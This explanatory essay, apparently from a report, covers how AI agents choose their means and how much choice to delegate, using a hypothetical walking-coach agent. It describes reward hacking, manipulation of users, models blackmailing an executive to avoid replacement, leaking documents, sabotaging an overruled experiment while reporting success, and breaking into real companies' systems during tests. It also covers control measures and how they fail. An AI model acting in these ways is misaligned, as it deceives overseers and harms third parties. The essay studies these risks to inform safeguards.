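Letting the bandit choose the type made no significant difference to the ratings, but letting the language model choose the wording raised them by about a point. This may be partly because participants wrote a few lines about their day, which the stock messages could not answer. For example, one participant wrote a whole paragraph and was asked for the number of minutes walked.

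The third and fourth rows have identical ratings, but the two systems made very different choices, which the ratings alone don't show. When left to choose, the language model used messages about the benefits of exercise 60% to 70% of the time, while the bandit spread its picks more evenly across the four types.

A useful log therefore covers every decision point, including those where the system did nothing. It should record what the system had observed, which options were open to it, the probability it gave to each, which one it took, and which version of the rules was in force. The probabilities are the easiest part to leave out and also the hardest to reconstruct. Without them, a reader can't distinguish a suggestion that HeartSteps sent at a probability of 0.8, where the algorithm made sending likely, from one sent at 0.1, where the algorithm made sending unlikely but the random draw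 produced a suggestion anyway.

E does not normally produce such probabilities, so its log should contain its instructions, the contacts and tools it could have used, any drafts it dropped, and every change a person made before approval. Repeated runs from the same starting point can then substitute for the missing probabilities. If E emails the same friend in 19 out of 20 runs, little of that choice is due to chance.

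The log shows what happened, and an experiment can show what would have happened otherwise. The judge changes one party's contribution at a time in a test copy and sees which decisions move. Suppose E has emailed a friend called Ana on a Tuesday afternoon to suggest a walk:

| What the judge changes | What happens | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Removes the designer's line "people walk more in company" | E moves a meeting and emails nobody | The designer had a large part in the kind of means |
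| Changes the walker's setting for quiet hours | The email goes out at six | The walker had a part in the timing |
| Makes Ana unavailable and another friend free | E writes to the other friend | E was choosing the recipient to fit the situation |
| Changes nothing and runs E again | The wording differs, but little else does | Chance had a part in the wording |

More than one party can contribute to a decision, so the judge will not always be able to attribute it to just one. For example, the designer's line about company steered E towards friends, and E picked Ana. If E writes to Ana even when she is away, the judge should look for another explanation, such as a setting that puts her at the top of the contact list.

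Some of the designer's influence may be hidden. The company that supplies E may have added instructions that the health service has never seen, such as a preference for email over phone calls. If the same model begins to phone people once those instructions are removed, the company had chosen the kind of means before the health service wrote any instructions. A preference that remains after they are removed probably comes from the model's training. The language model's preference for messages about the benefits of exercise could also come from training, or it could be a sound judgement, since participants did rate those messages highest. To find out, a judge could give the model a record in which those messages regularly fail and see whether it picks something else.

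## Predicting what a more agentic system will choose

A health service can learn from a table of who decides what that version E picks the recipient, but it can't learn which friend E will write to or whether E will do something else. To predict that, a judge has to follow the choice as the system makes it.

### From candidates to a choice

A system that chooses its own means goes through roughly five steps:

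1. It generates candidate interventions.
2. It predicts what each one would do.
3. It scores each prediction by the measured goal.
4. It carries out the candidate with the highest score.
5. It observes the result and revises its predictions or its list.

The health service wants the person to walk more, but E can only check the number in the phone's step log, so that number is the measured goal. Suppose E has three ideas on a slow afternoon:

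| Candidate | Recorded steps added | Real steps added |
|---|---|---|
| Send a reminder | 300 | 300 |
| Arrange a walk with a colleague | 700 | 700 |
| Edit the log | 3,000 | 0 |

If E can only send reminders, the person walks 300 extra steps. If it can also contact the colleague, she walks 700. If it can also write to the log, it edits the log, and she walks no extra steps.

Let S(a) be the score of action a, and let B be a list of options that contains everything on a shorter list A. Then:

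max over B of S(a) ≥ max over A of S(a)

Adding options can never lower the best score, because every option on the short list is still on the long one. The real value of the chosen option can fall, because the system doesn't choose by real value. In the example, the score rises from 300 to 700 to 3,000, while the real gain goes from 300 to 700 to zero. Extra options are harmless as long as the highest-scoring option is also the best one in reality.

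The system's choice depends on its ability as well as its access. If an attempt to edit the log works with probability p and otherwise adds nothing, its expected score is 3,000p, which beats the walk when p is above about 23%. A version of E that succeeds one time in ten would arrange the walk, while a more capable version with the same instruction that succeeds half the time would edit the log. Good behaviour in a weak system is therefore poor evidence of how a more capable successor will behave.

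The inequality applies to the best score a system could attain, and a real system may score lower because its predictions contain errors. Suppose E considers 20 messages that would each add exactly 300 steps, and its predictions have a standard deviation of 100 around the true value. The highest of the 20 predictions will average about 487. E will send that message, but it will add only 300 steps. The more messages E considers, the more likely it is that the top one ranks first because of a prediction error.

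Language-model agents sometimes write out something close to this calculation, though they don't carry it out before every action. In one experiment from Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Claude Sonnet 3.6 was handling a fictional company's email. It found that an executive was about to replace it and was having an affair. It listed five options with pros and cons: accept the replacement, threaten to expose the affair, tell his wife, tell all the staff, or ask him to talk. It noted that talking was unlikely to work in time and sent the threat.

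More often, the candidates come from training, which also makes a model reject some of them. E might never consider editing the log, or might consider it and reject it as dishonest. A judge should therefore look for the option with the highest score, and then for anything besides the score that would keep the system from choosing it.

### What each dimension adds

A system that can choose its actions flexibly has more options and, more importantly, new kinds of options. Version C can learn which of its four messages works best, but none of those messages edits a log or involves a colleague.

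A system that plans also takes actions that score nothing by themselves. Suppose E needs the walker's permission to write to the log. Asking on Monday gains no steps that day, so a system that considers only its next action will send a 300-step reminder instead. A system that looks two days ahead compares 600 steps from two reminders with 3,000 from asking on Monday and editing the log on Tuesday, so it asks. The request might look routine to the walker. Most preparation, though, is as innocent as it looks, such as asking a friend which evenings she has free.

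Preparatory steps can lead a system to do things only distantly related to its task. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) describes a test in which Claude Mythos 5 needed an email account. It needed a phone number to register one, and it looked for cryptocurrency to pay for the number.

Policy updating moves a system towards whatever has scored well, even by accident. Suppose C is rewarded for recorded steps, and it sends a message telling the walker that there are only 500 steps to go before midnight. The walker, already in bed, shakes the phone until the count goes up. C will send that message more and more often. It cannot edit the log and has no information about the shaking, but its message inflates the count by prompting the walker to shake the phone.

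With language models, much of this happens in training. Anthropic trained a variant of Claude Opus 4.8 in settings that encouraged "reward hacking", or getting a high score without doing the task as intended. In a simplified simulation of a real incident, the variant attacked an outside company in 38% of runs. None of the eight ordinary models in the comparison did so.

### Influence on people as a means

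E can also raise its score by changing the walker herself. *The problem of behaviour and preference manipulation in AI systems* (Ashton and Franklin, 2022) starts from a remark by the computer scientist Stuart Russell that a recommender system's environment is the user's mind, which the system learns to modify to get more reward. Ashton and Franklin add that a learning system is often not neutral towards the preferences it learns. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) calls preference change an externality of behaviour change, as pollution is an externality of manufacturing.

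Suppose E sets up a weekly league table among the walker's friends, and a year later competitive messages work better on her than any others. She may have been competitive all along, she may have become competitive for reasons of her own, or E may have made her competitive. Ashton and Franklin point out that these explanations become hard to tell apart when a system learns repeatedly from the same people.

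A comparison group without the programme would help. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) discusses attempts to estimate "natural shifts", the changes people would have gone through without the system. Comparing the walker with herself on the first day is a worse method, because we would blame E for everything that has happened to her since, including changes she is glad of.

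Influence is not always manipulation. Carroll and colleagues find that definitions of manipulation draw on four marks:

- Incentive: influencing the person would increase the system's reward in training.
- Intent: one can understand the system as reasoning or planning about how the influence serves its objective.
- Covertness: the person is unaware of how the system is trying to change them.
- Harm: the influence leaves the person worse off, on some account of what that means.

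Suppose E writes to the walker's friend Ana and suggests that she invite the walker out without mentioning E. The walker has a pleasant evening and adds 2,000 steps. E had an incentive to influence the walker, probably intended to, and did so covertly. Whether this was harmful is debatable, because the walker enjoyed herself but might object strongly if she learned that software was arranging her friendships. Carroll and colleagues note the same difficulty with well-meant nudges, which can benefit people while bypassing their judgement.

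A system with an incentive to manipulate people won't necessarily do so, since it may have had too little data or training to learn how. A language model can also pick up manipulative habits by imitating human writing, even if its reward doesn't depend on them. Looking further ahead gives a system more opportunity to manipulate people. For example, a recommender could make somebody addicted over many recommendations, but not with just one.

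There is experimental evidence that this can happen with an ordinary-looking goal. The talk *Targeted Manipulation & Deception* reports that language models trained to get a thumbs-up from users learned to manipulate and deceive them. In one example, a model planned to make quitting sound like a bad idea and to leave out the negative consequences of carrying on.

### Telling a chosen means from a side effect

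When an intervention has several effects, a judge needs to know which of them the system intended. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott et al., 2024) offers a test. An agent intended an outcome if another action would become just as good for the agent once that outcome was guaranteed under it. For example, Alice waters her plants to make them grow. If they were certain to grow anyway, she would no longer want to water them, so she intended the growth.

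In a simplified notation, the agent chose action a with the intention of causing outcome o if there is an alternative a′ such that:

score(a) ≤ score(a′, with o guaranteed)

Suppose E emails Ana and mentions how little the walker has been moving. Ana invites the walker out, which adds 200 steps. The walker also feels ashamed, which adds another 400. Ana feels awkward, which adds none. E could have sent a reminder instead, which would have added 300 steps.

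| What is guaranteed in any case | Score of the email | Score of the reminder |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 600 | 300 |
| The walker's shame | 600 | 700 |
| Ana's awkwardness | 600 | 300 |

If the walker were going to feel ashamed anyway, the reminder would be the better choice, so E sent the email partly to shame her. If Ana were going to feel awkward anyway, the email would still be the better choice, so her awkwardness was a side effect.

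An agent may foresee a side effect without intending it. In an example from Ward and colleagues, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing that the fire will destroy Alice's car. They use "intend" to mean what lawyers call direct intent, and in that sense Bob does not intend to destroy the car. Few people would excuse him for that reason, so a judge should list what E foresaw as well as what it intended.

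The test also covers intermediate steps. A robot that has to fetch coffee intends to get the beans and work the machine, because it would skip either step if the result were already certain. If someone might switch it off before the coffee is ready, it intends to prevent that for the same reason.

An agent can have several reasons for an action, none of them sufficient alone. Suppose Alice gives to charity to help people, to look good and to save tax, but would keep the money if giving brought only one of these benefits. Ward and colleagues therefore look for the smallest set of outcomes that would make another action as good if it also produced them. This set leaves out side effects of giving, such as receiving the charity's newsletter.

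Nobody can read E's scores directly, so Ward and colleagues add a version that relies only on behaviour, in which they fix the outcome and see whether the system acts differently. They told GPT-4 to get a user to say "banana", and it dropped hints about a long yellow fruit. It stopped hinting when the user had already said the word, but continued when the user said "apple".

The method can mislead if the change alters more than the outcome. GPT-4 translated some French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Taken at face value, this implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user. Ward and colleagues suggest that the extra sentence may have made GPT-4 recognise what the text was about or changed how it weighed helpfulness against harm. A judge who tests E for shaming should therefore let the simulated walker feel ashamed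 for an unrelated reason, without using words that would make E avoid the subject.

### Wrong goals

A bad choice of means can come from a wrong goal, a false belief about the situation, or a limit that the system ignored. In the log-editing example, the goal was wrong, because the designers set E to raise recorded steps when they wanted real ones.

A system can also learn the wrong goal even when its designers have measured the right one. Ward and colleagues discuss a program trained on CoinRun, a video game in which the player has to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right of the level. When researchers later put it directly in front of the program, the program ignored it and ran to the end of the level. A version trained with coins in varied places pursued the coin.

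A language model can likewise pursue a goal in practice that differs from its instruction. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes how Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop, a fridge and some baskets, in the company's San Francisco office for about a month. Its instruction was to make a profit. It chose the stock, suppliers and prices, and people did the physical work.

Claude lost money. When one customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that cost $15 online, Claude only promised to keep the request in mind. It sold metal cubes for less than it had paid for them. It also gave a 25% discount to Anthropic employees, who made up 99% of its customers by one employee's estimate. When that employee questioned the discount, Claude announced an end to discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

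Predictions based on the profit goal alone would have got many of these choices wrong. Anthropic suspects that training Claude as a helpful assistant made it far too willing to agree to requests. That would explain the discounts better than it would explain the lost sale, which looks more like incompetence.

The person giving the instructions can also supply the wrong goal. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) put GPT-5.5 on the laptop of a fictional founder who was closing his company and hiding a $35,000 payment to himself. In one run, the model sent misleading notices to 11 investors and removed the payment from a file, though it refused to rewrite the board minutes. In another, it secretly warned the investors after the founder had told it to stop. The model took opposite sides in the same scenario, so one run would have been a poor basis for predicting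 the next.

### False beliefs about the situation

In four incidents that Anthropic assessed in September 2026, Claude models broke into the systems of real organisations during cybersecurity exercises. Each model had to find a piece of secret information on a fictional company's machine. According to the instructions, the models had no internet access, but a misconfigured test environment gave them access. The instructions also did not name the systems that were part of the exercise. The incidents covered seven runs of roughly 10 to 34 hours each.

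Claude Opus 4.7 failed to find the secret where it was supposed to look, then came across a real company with almost the same name as the fictional one. Anthropic later replayed the run and put questions to the model at various points. It answered that the company was real 89% of the time, and that it had permission to enter the company's system 75% of the time. Its mistake was about permission, as further replays confirmed:

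| What Anthropic added to the replay | Share of replays in which the model acted against the company |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 69% |
| A record showing that the business was years old | 67% |
| A notice that access was not permitted | 23%, mostly just reading |
| A message from the operator prohibiting access | 0% |

An internal research model made a different mistake. When its target shut down partway through the exercise, the model went looking for it. It tested whether the internet it had reached was real, concluded that it was a sealed copy, and broke into an unrelated system. It stopped when it recognised the name of a real company. That was partly luck, since the model stopped in only 5.5% of replays from the same point. When Anthropic inserted into its reasoning a statement that the company was real, the model stopped every time.

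The worst case is harder to classify. Claude Mythos 5 put malicious software into a public code library, 15 outside machines installed it, and the model used a password or key that one of them leaked to enter a security company's database. The model wrote repeatedly that it was in a simulation. When Anthropic showed separate copies of the model the same evidence one piece at a time, the copies judged that 79% of it came from real systems, but the model had clearly labelled only about 1% that way during the run.

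Anthropic then strengthened the evidence that the target was real at the point where the model committed to the upload. The model acknowledged that the target might be real in 88% of replays, up from about 11%, but it still went ahead about as often as before, in roughly 45% of replays. Only a flat statement that the system was live on the public internet stopped it from using that route. The false belief may therefore have been as much an excuse as a cause. Anthropic had attributed the attacks in July to a belief that the targets were simulated, but it withdrew that explanation in September because the explanation relied on what the models wrote about their own beliefs.

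Other companies have had similar cases. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) notes that OpenAI disclosed on July 21 that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment. Meta and Google have confirmed that their models entered real companies' systems during tests, according to CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (August 2026) and The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (September 2026).

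Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate test in which the UK AI Security Institute had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access. The model took a series of unauthorised actions there too, so this behaviour does not require a wrongly configured connection.

### Ignored limits

Sometimes a system breaks a clear rule even when it has the facts. Anthropic ran the scenario with the executive's affair on 16 models from several companies, 100 times each, and varied the pressure on them. In some versions the executive's company planned to replace the model, and in others the company's plans conflicted with the goal in the model's instructions. In a second scenario, the model could leak secret documents to a rival firm that shared the model's goal.

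| Model | Blackmail: replacement and goal conflict | Blackmail: replacement only | Leak: goal conflict only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% | 57% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% | 73% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | About 0% | 99% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 66% | 73% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | About 0% | About 0% | 44% |

Without a threat or a conflict, no model blackmailed anyone, and only one model leaked anything, once in 100 runs. Many of the models wrote that an action was unethical and then took it. Adding explicit prohibitions, including one against using personal affairs as leverage, reduced blackmail by Claude Opus 4 from 96% to 37%, and leaks from 96% to 75%.

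Claude Opus 4 leaked documents much more often with some goals than with others. In tests of eight goals that conflicted with the company's, it leaked documents in 84% of runs when its goal was individual autonomy and in 2% when its goal was to put ethical principles first.

A limit can also become less effective as a run goes on. Anthropic inserted a reminder of the exercise's boundaries into replays of the Mythos 5 incident. The model stopped 90% of the time when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but only 40% of the time when it had taken three more turns after reading it. E could take thousands of actions between reading a rule at the top of its instructions and needing to apply it.

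Models that ignore a limit may differ in how they do it. Lynch and colleagues gave 12 models the role of a research agent that had objected to an experiment. The project leader had overruled the objection, and the job was due to run that night. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered in 19 of 20 runs and hid it in 11. In one of those 11 runs, it reasoned that cancelling the job would alert the team, so it made the job run on zeros instead of the intended data and reported success. Claude Opus 4.6 interfered in 13 of 20 runs but told the team each time. Both models had the same setting and tools, so a judge cannot assume that one model will choose the same means as another.

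### Whether staged tests force the choice

One can object that these experiments show little about ordinary use, because the researchers left the models no good option. Anthropic acknowledges this about its blackmail scenario. The emails implied that staff had already tried to change the executive's mind, that the rest of the board was out of reach and that his likely successors agreed with him. Anthropic also repeatedly revised the prompts to make two of its own models misbehave more. The executive's affair appeared so close to the threat of replacement that a model might have used it only because it seemed to be there for that purpose.

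*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) gives this some support. It traces the blackmail mainly to gaps in safety training, which had consisted almost entirely of conversations without tools. In an unfamiliar situation, the model treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and continued it the way stories about AI often go. It misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

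The objection is right that the 96% figure does not predict how often office assistants will blackmail people. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts from its testing and training for incidents like the four break-ins and found no others as severe. However, the automated search could have missed some, and probably few of those transcripts offered a similar opportunity.

It is weaker as a reason to dismiss the results. A model that is acting out a story still sends real emails if it has a working email account. Claude Opus 4 also behaved worse when it appeared to take the scenario seriously. When Anthropic asked it to first consider whether it was in a test, it blackmailed in 55.1% of the runs where it concluded the situation was real and 6.5% of the runs where it concluded it was being evaluated.

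Forced choices also arise by accident. In two of the break-ins, the model's target had become unreachable, so it could not complete the task honestly. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to abandon the exercise, but the command didn't work because of another configuration error. It tried seven more times during the run, and meanwhile broke into somebody else's machine. When Anthropic replayed the research model's run with a working way to give up, the model gave up every time, within four turns of finding its target unreachable.

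Newer models do better, with caveats. In a staged version of the exercise, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of 150 runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. The two newer models did so only after writing that the situation was simulated, which was correct in this case.

A low score on a familiar test can mislead too. Kutasov and colleagues report that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a blackmail rate near zero after training on similar dilemmas, but still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5. Teaching the reasons worked better. In experiments with Claude Sonnet 4, training on examples of a model refusing to misbehave lowered the rate of misbehavior from 22% to 15%, while examples that also explained the refusal lowered it to about 3%. A much smaller set of conversations, in which the model advised people on their own ethical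 dilemmas, did equally well.

### When open means worked

Letting an AI system choose its own methods often produces what people hoped for. Anthropic asked Claude to design eight quantum circuits, described each one's task in ordinary language, and supplied a program that graded every attempt. With little human help, Claude beat the best published designs, sometimes by a factor of ten or more. The score was close to the real aim, since a circuit that passes a reliable test is a good circuit. There was also no risk that a design would upset other people.

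Claude did some things well even though the shop lost money. It quickly found suppliers for a Dutch chocolate milk that someone requested, turned an employee's suggestion into a pre-order service, and refused requests for harmful goods. Anthropic's *Project Vend: Phase two* (2025) reports that newer models with better tools largely eliminated the loss-making weeks. One of the most effective changes was making Claude check prices and delivery times before it answered a customer.

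A second AI agent, which Anthropic had made chief executive to impose discipline, helped much less. It approved about eight times as many requests for lenient treatment of customers as it refused. The two agents also nearly agreed to a contract for onions at a fixed future price, which a 1958 US law forbids. They dropped the plan as soon as a member of staff told them about the law, as one would expect when the cause is ignorance of the law.

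On most days, as on the shop's better ones, E has an honest way to add steps, and it is usually easier than cheating. To find out whether E would edit the log, a judge should therefore simulate a day when the walker has a broken ankle, the target is still 7,000 steps, the log is writable and nobody answers E's questions, rather than a dry day when a friend is free at six. The judge can then repeat the test with one added sentence telling E that it may report the target as out of reach.

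## Deciding how much of the choice to leave to the system

If the health service has given version E read-only access to the step log, E cannot edit the log on the day of the broken ankle. Removing an action is the simplest way to restrain a system's choices. The service could also limit how far ahead E acts, control changes to its policy, or require a person's approval for certain kinds of intervention. Each measure removes something useful, takes somebody's time and can fail.

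### Limiting the means

If the service removed the option to edit the log, E would use its slow afternoon to arrange the 700-step walk with a colleague. If the service removed the walk too, E would send the 300-step reminder, and the walker would take 400 fewer steps. Giving E fewer options is therefore not better in itself, and the service should remove only those that could score far more than they are worth.

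People do most of the work before launch, but they have to do more whenever E needs something new. Sandboxing, which isolates an agent's tools so that they cannot do damage, has the same drawback. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes it as safe but needing a lot of upkeep, because someone has to configure each new capability. If a walking group moved its bookings to a new website, E could not use the site until a member of staff had added it.

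The restriction fails if another tool can do the same job. For example, if the step log has a web page for correcting mistakes, E can edit the log through its browser. The service should therefore tell a test copy of E to change the log by any means it can find.

### Limiting the horizon

The service could end E's run every night and delete its unfinished plans. This one-day limit would rule out interventions that need preparation on an earlier day. Suppose E can do one thing a day, and it has to ask the colleague on Monday for a 700-step walk on Tuesday. Under the limit, E would instead send a reminder on both days and gain only 600 steps in total. The limit blocks harmful preparation as well as useful preparation, so it would also stop E from asking on Monday for permission to edit the log on Tuesday.

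Applying this limit takes almost no staff time, but somebody else has to do the long-range planning, such as enrolling the walker in a ten-week course.

A short planning horizon fails if plans are stored somewhere else. If E writes "ask about the log again tomorrow" in its notes, the plan carries over to the next day. Short-sighted choices can also add up to harm that E never planned. Ten polite emails to the walker's friend Ana might each be reasonable on the day but a nuisance together. A monthly cap on emails would prevent that better than a shorter horizon.

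### Freezing or reviewing policy updates

A frozen policy keeps behaving as it did when the service tested it, even after the walker's life has changed. In the earlier test with two messages, a programme that kept sending the wrong one lost 0.3 walks a day. If staff review E's proposed updates once a month, a change in the walker's habits goes unaddressed for about 15 days on average, which means a loss of 4.5 walks. Weekly reviews reduce the loss to about one walk.

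At ten minutes each, weekly reviews take nearly nine hours a year for each walker, and monthly reviews take two. For a thousand walkers, weekly reviews would take about five people working full time. A service of that size might review only the updates that affect other people, and let E learn without review which hour suits the walker.

Freezing fails when it covers only one of the places where a system stores what it learns. E's weights may stay fixed while its notes file grows, or the company that supplies E may replace the model. Notes are easier to review than weights. A staff member can read "she goes out when Ana mentions her weight" and delete it. Nobody can read a change to billions of weights that way, so the service would have to test the model before and after the change.

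### Requiring approval

Requiring approval keeps the action available to the system but lets a person refuse it. The main drawback is delay. If Ana is free at six and the walker doesn't see E's request until nine, the walk won't happen.

The time approval takes depends on which actions need it. If E makes 20 proposals a day and each takes half a minute to check, the walker spends about 61 hours a year checking them. If only messages and calls to other people need approval, and E proposes two of these a week, she spends less than an hour a year.

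A simple formula shows whether the checking is worthwhile:

Minutes per bad action caught = t / (p × d)

Here t is the number of minutes it takes to check a proposal, p is the share of proposals that are bad, and d is the share of bad ones that the person catches. If one proposal in 50 is bad and the walker catches 90% of those, she spends about 28 minutes checking for each bad proposal she stops. That is reasonable for stopping an email that could embarrass her in front of a friend, but a lot of time for stopping a badly worded reminder to herself. If she gets careless and catches only 10%, the figure rises to 250 minutes.

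People do get careless. Anthropic calls this "approval fatigue" and gives it as a reason for building auto mode, in which software decides whether an action can go ahead. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, agrees that asking people to click "OK" every few steps will not make agents safe. He prefers auto mode, but points out that it would have let the action through in 11% of cases. He worries more about prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material the agent will read. For example, a walking group's web page could contain a hidden instruction for E to forward the walker's contacts.

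Approval also fails if the rule is too narrow. If it covers only emails and calls, E could add Ana to a calendar event without approval, and the calendar would automatically send her an invitation. A rule that covers any message that reaches another person would include the invitation.

### One division for version E

The service can combine these restraints. For each part of the intervention, it can ask who would suffer from a mistake and whether anyone could undo it:

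| Part of the intervention | Who decides | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Wording of messages to the walker | E | A clumsy message does little harm, and she can complain |
| Timing of those messages | E, outside her quiet hours | E can see her calendar and the weather |
| Contacting anyone else | E proposes, and the walker approves the full text | Nobody can unsend an email, and her friends never signed up |
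| Changing the step log | The walker, because E can only read it | E has no honest need to change it |
| Lasting notes about the walker | E writes them, and staff can delete them | A bad note can affect months of messages |
| When to stop | The service, which sets an end date | E's instruction does not include one |

E should also be free to report that it cannot reach the target, so that it has an honest option when this happens.

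Requiring approval would be the wrong way to restrict E's write access to the step log. Approval makes sense for actions that are sometimes useful, but E never needs to write to the log, so an approval button would only create the risk that someone carelessly allows it.

The walker's approval protects the walker better than it protects Ana, who might be tired of invitations that the walker is happy to send. Each email should therefore state that software wrote it and let Ana opt out of future ones.

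Letting E choose its wording freely also carries a risk, because E could learn to shame the walker even without contacting anyone else. A member of staff could check for this by reading 20 of its messages a month, which would take about ten minutes.

### How much people delegate in practice

The best data on delegation come from programming. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) covers its Claude Code, which by default asks for approval before each action. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for people with about 750 sessions.

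Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it stops.) Anthropic attributes this to people moving from approving each step to watching and stepping in. That is plausible, but experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more correction. Users interrupted most often to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), and next most often because Claude was slow or doing too much (17%).

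Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile of turn length rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes, then fell somewhat. The median stayed at around 45 seconds. The rise was smooth even when new models came out, so better models are probably not the only cause.

Anthropic also examined nearly a million tool calls by its customers' agents. A person appeared to be involved in 73% of them, though Claude made these classifications and tended to overestimate human involvement. Involvement was lower for complex tasks (67%) than for the simplest (87%). Only 0.8% of the actions appeared irreversible. Anthropic gives emailing a customer as an example, so E's emails to friends would also count.

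Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (June 2026) shows which decisions people hand over. In about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, people made about 70% of the decisions on what to do, which approach to take and what counted as finished, but only 20% of the decisions on how to carry out the work, such as which files to change.

People who knew more about the task delegated more of the work. An expert's instruction led to about 12 actions on average, compared with five for a novice's. Sessions also ended in verified success more often when the user had at least intermediate knowledge (28% to 33%, compared with 15% for novices). This is only a correlation, but it suggests that people can keep control of the goal while leaving most of the execution to the system.

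These habits may not carry over to work like E's. Programmers can test code before they release it and restore the old version if it fails, but the walker cannot test an invitation on Ana first.

### What autonomy levels measure

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 widely used agents as they stood at the end of 2025. It used Feng, McDonald and Zhang's five levels of autonomy, in which the user is an operator at level 1, then a collaborator, a consultant, an approver and, at level 5, an observer.

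| Kind of product | Usual levels |
|---|---|
| Chat assistants with tools | 1 to 3 |
| Browser agents | 4 to 5 |
| Business agents, during design | 1 to 2 |
| Business agents, after launch | 3 to 5 |

The levels measure the user's part in the work, not the system's ability. Perplexity's browser agent, Comet, is at levels 4 to 5 because it works without further input once it has a request. ChatGPT Agent is at levels 2 to 4 and asks before sensitive steps such as paying. The levels are also a poor guide to what an agent might damage, so the service would still have to check whether E could write to the log.

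The restraints in these products vary. Some programming agents ask before they edit a file or run a command, while some browser agents ask only before high-risk steps such as logging in or paying. Staufer and colleagues found a documented way to pause or stop 20 of the 30 agents. They found none for four others, which run by themselves. For 21 agents, they found no default practice of telling people they are dealing with AI, so someone in Ana's position might never learn that an AI wrote to her.

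Staufer and colleagues relied on public information and did not test the agents, so the agents may have undocumented controls. The AI Agent Index's *Further Details* reports that only four of the 13 most autonomous agents had published safety evaluations of the agent itself.

### The dispute over full autonomy

Mitchell and colleagues argue that nobody should develop fully autonomous agents, which they define as systems that can write and run their own code beyond predefined constraints. At lower levels of autonomy, developers decide which functions exist, so they can block actions such as communicating with outsiders. An agent that writes new code could create a way to do so that nobody foresaw.

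"Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed" accepts that more autonomous agents can be more helpful and efficient, but finds no clear benefit in giving up human control completely. It cites a false alarm in 1980, when computers reported more than 2,000 Soviet missiles heading for North America. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people compared different warning systems and found the mistake.

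Supporters of full autonomy argue that it could help explain human intelligence and make up for human error. Some also expect an AI with general human-level abilities to be fully autonomous, and hope it would help end hunger or climate change. Mitchell and colleagues reply that people should keep some control even over such a system.

The claim that risk rises with autonomy rests on research, product claims and news reports rather than on counts of accidents, so the evidence is better at showing that risk rises than by how much. Risk also depends on what the action can damage. When Claude rated groups of tool calls from 1 to 10 for autonomy and risk for Anthropic's February study, sending meeting reminders averaged 7.6 for autonomy and 1.7 for risk, while moving containers of reactive chemicals in a laboratory averaged 2.9 and 4.8.

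The definition also needs care. Mitchell and colleagues' table of levels puts any agent that creates and runs new code at the top, which would now include ordinary programming agents. Their text adds the condition of going beyond predefined constraints, which is a better basis for a ban. If E writes a short script to compare walking routes, the script adds little danger as long as it cannot reach anything E couldn't already reach.

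The case for delegation is that the system can use information that the person who wrote the rules months ago did not have. E, for example, can check the forecast, the walker's calendar and Ana's latest reply. Suppose a fixed hour suits the walker on half of all days, and E finds a suitable hour on 80% of them. Leaving the timing to E would give her nine more well-timed reminders a month. But extra information helps only where raising the system's score also serves the person's interests. Where it doesn't, more information about the step log could make E better at falsifying it.

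Anthropic opposes laws that would require people to approve every action, because they would "create friction without necessarily producing safety benefits". It wants people to be able to monitor agents and step in. Anthropic sells agents and so has an interest in lighter rules, but approval fatigue is a good reason to doubt blanket approval. However, monitoring comes too late for actions that nobody can undo, such as sending an email that Ana may have read by the time the walker interrupts E.

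Boddy and Joseph propose regulating agency itself, using the "agency sliders" they propose building. They expect the sliders, which read a model's internal activity, to be harder for the model to deceive than checks on its output. Regulators could require agency tests before release, as they require crash tests for cars, and set stricter limits on agency for sensitive uses. Insurers could charge more for agents with higher readings, and the law could forbid developing agents above a maximum reading.

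All of this depends on the sliders, which are still untested. They would also miss E's simplest failure, because editing a writable log takes one action and hardly any persistence. Limits on agency would therefore need to be combined with limits on tools.

### Two developers' codes

The company that trains a model shapes how it will treat a health service's rules before the service sets any. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, from October 2026, relies heavily on the model's judgement. As models take more consequential actions, OpenAI wants them to understand people's intentions and values well enough to handle situations their instructions do not cover.

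There are limits on deciding how much of the choice to leave to the system. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by both. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定 5つの価値で組み替え、人による停止・修正への協力明記* (2026) notes a new principle that models should cooperate when people monitor, correct or stop them.

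Microsoft's draft code of conduct, from September 2026, puts more weight on fixed rules. The 37-page document is meant to guide the company's models from 2027 (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*). According to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (September 2026), the code ranks human control above finishing a task and requires a model to fail a task rather than work around the rules.

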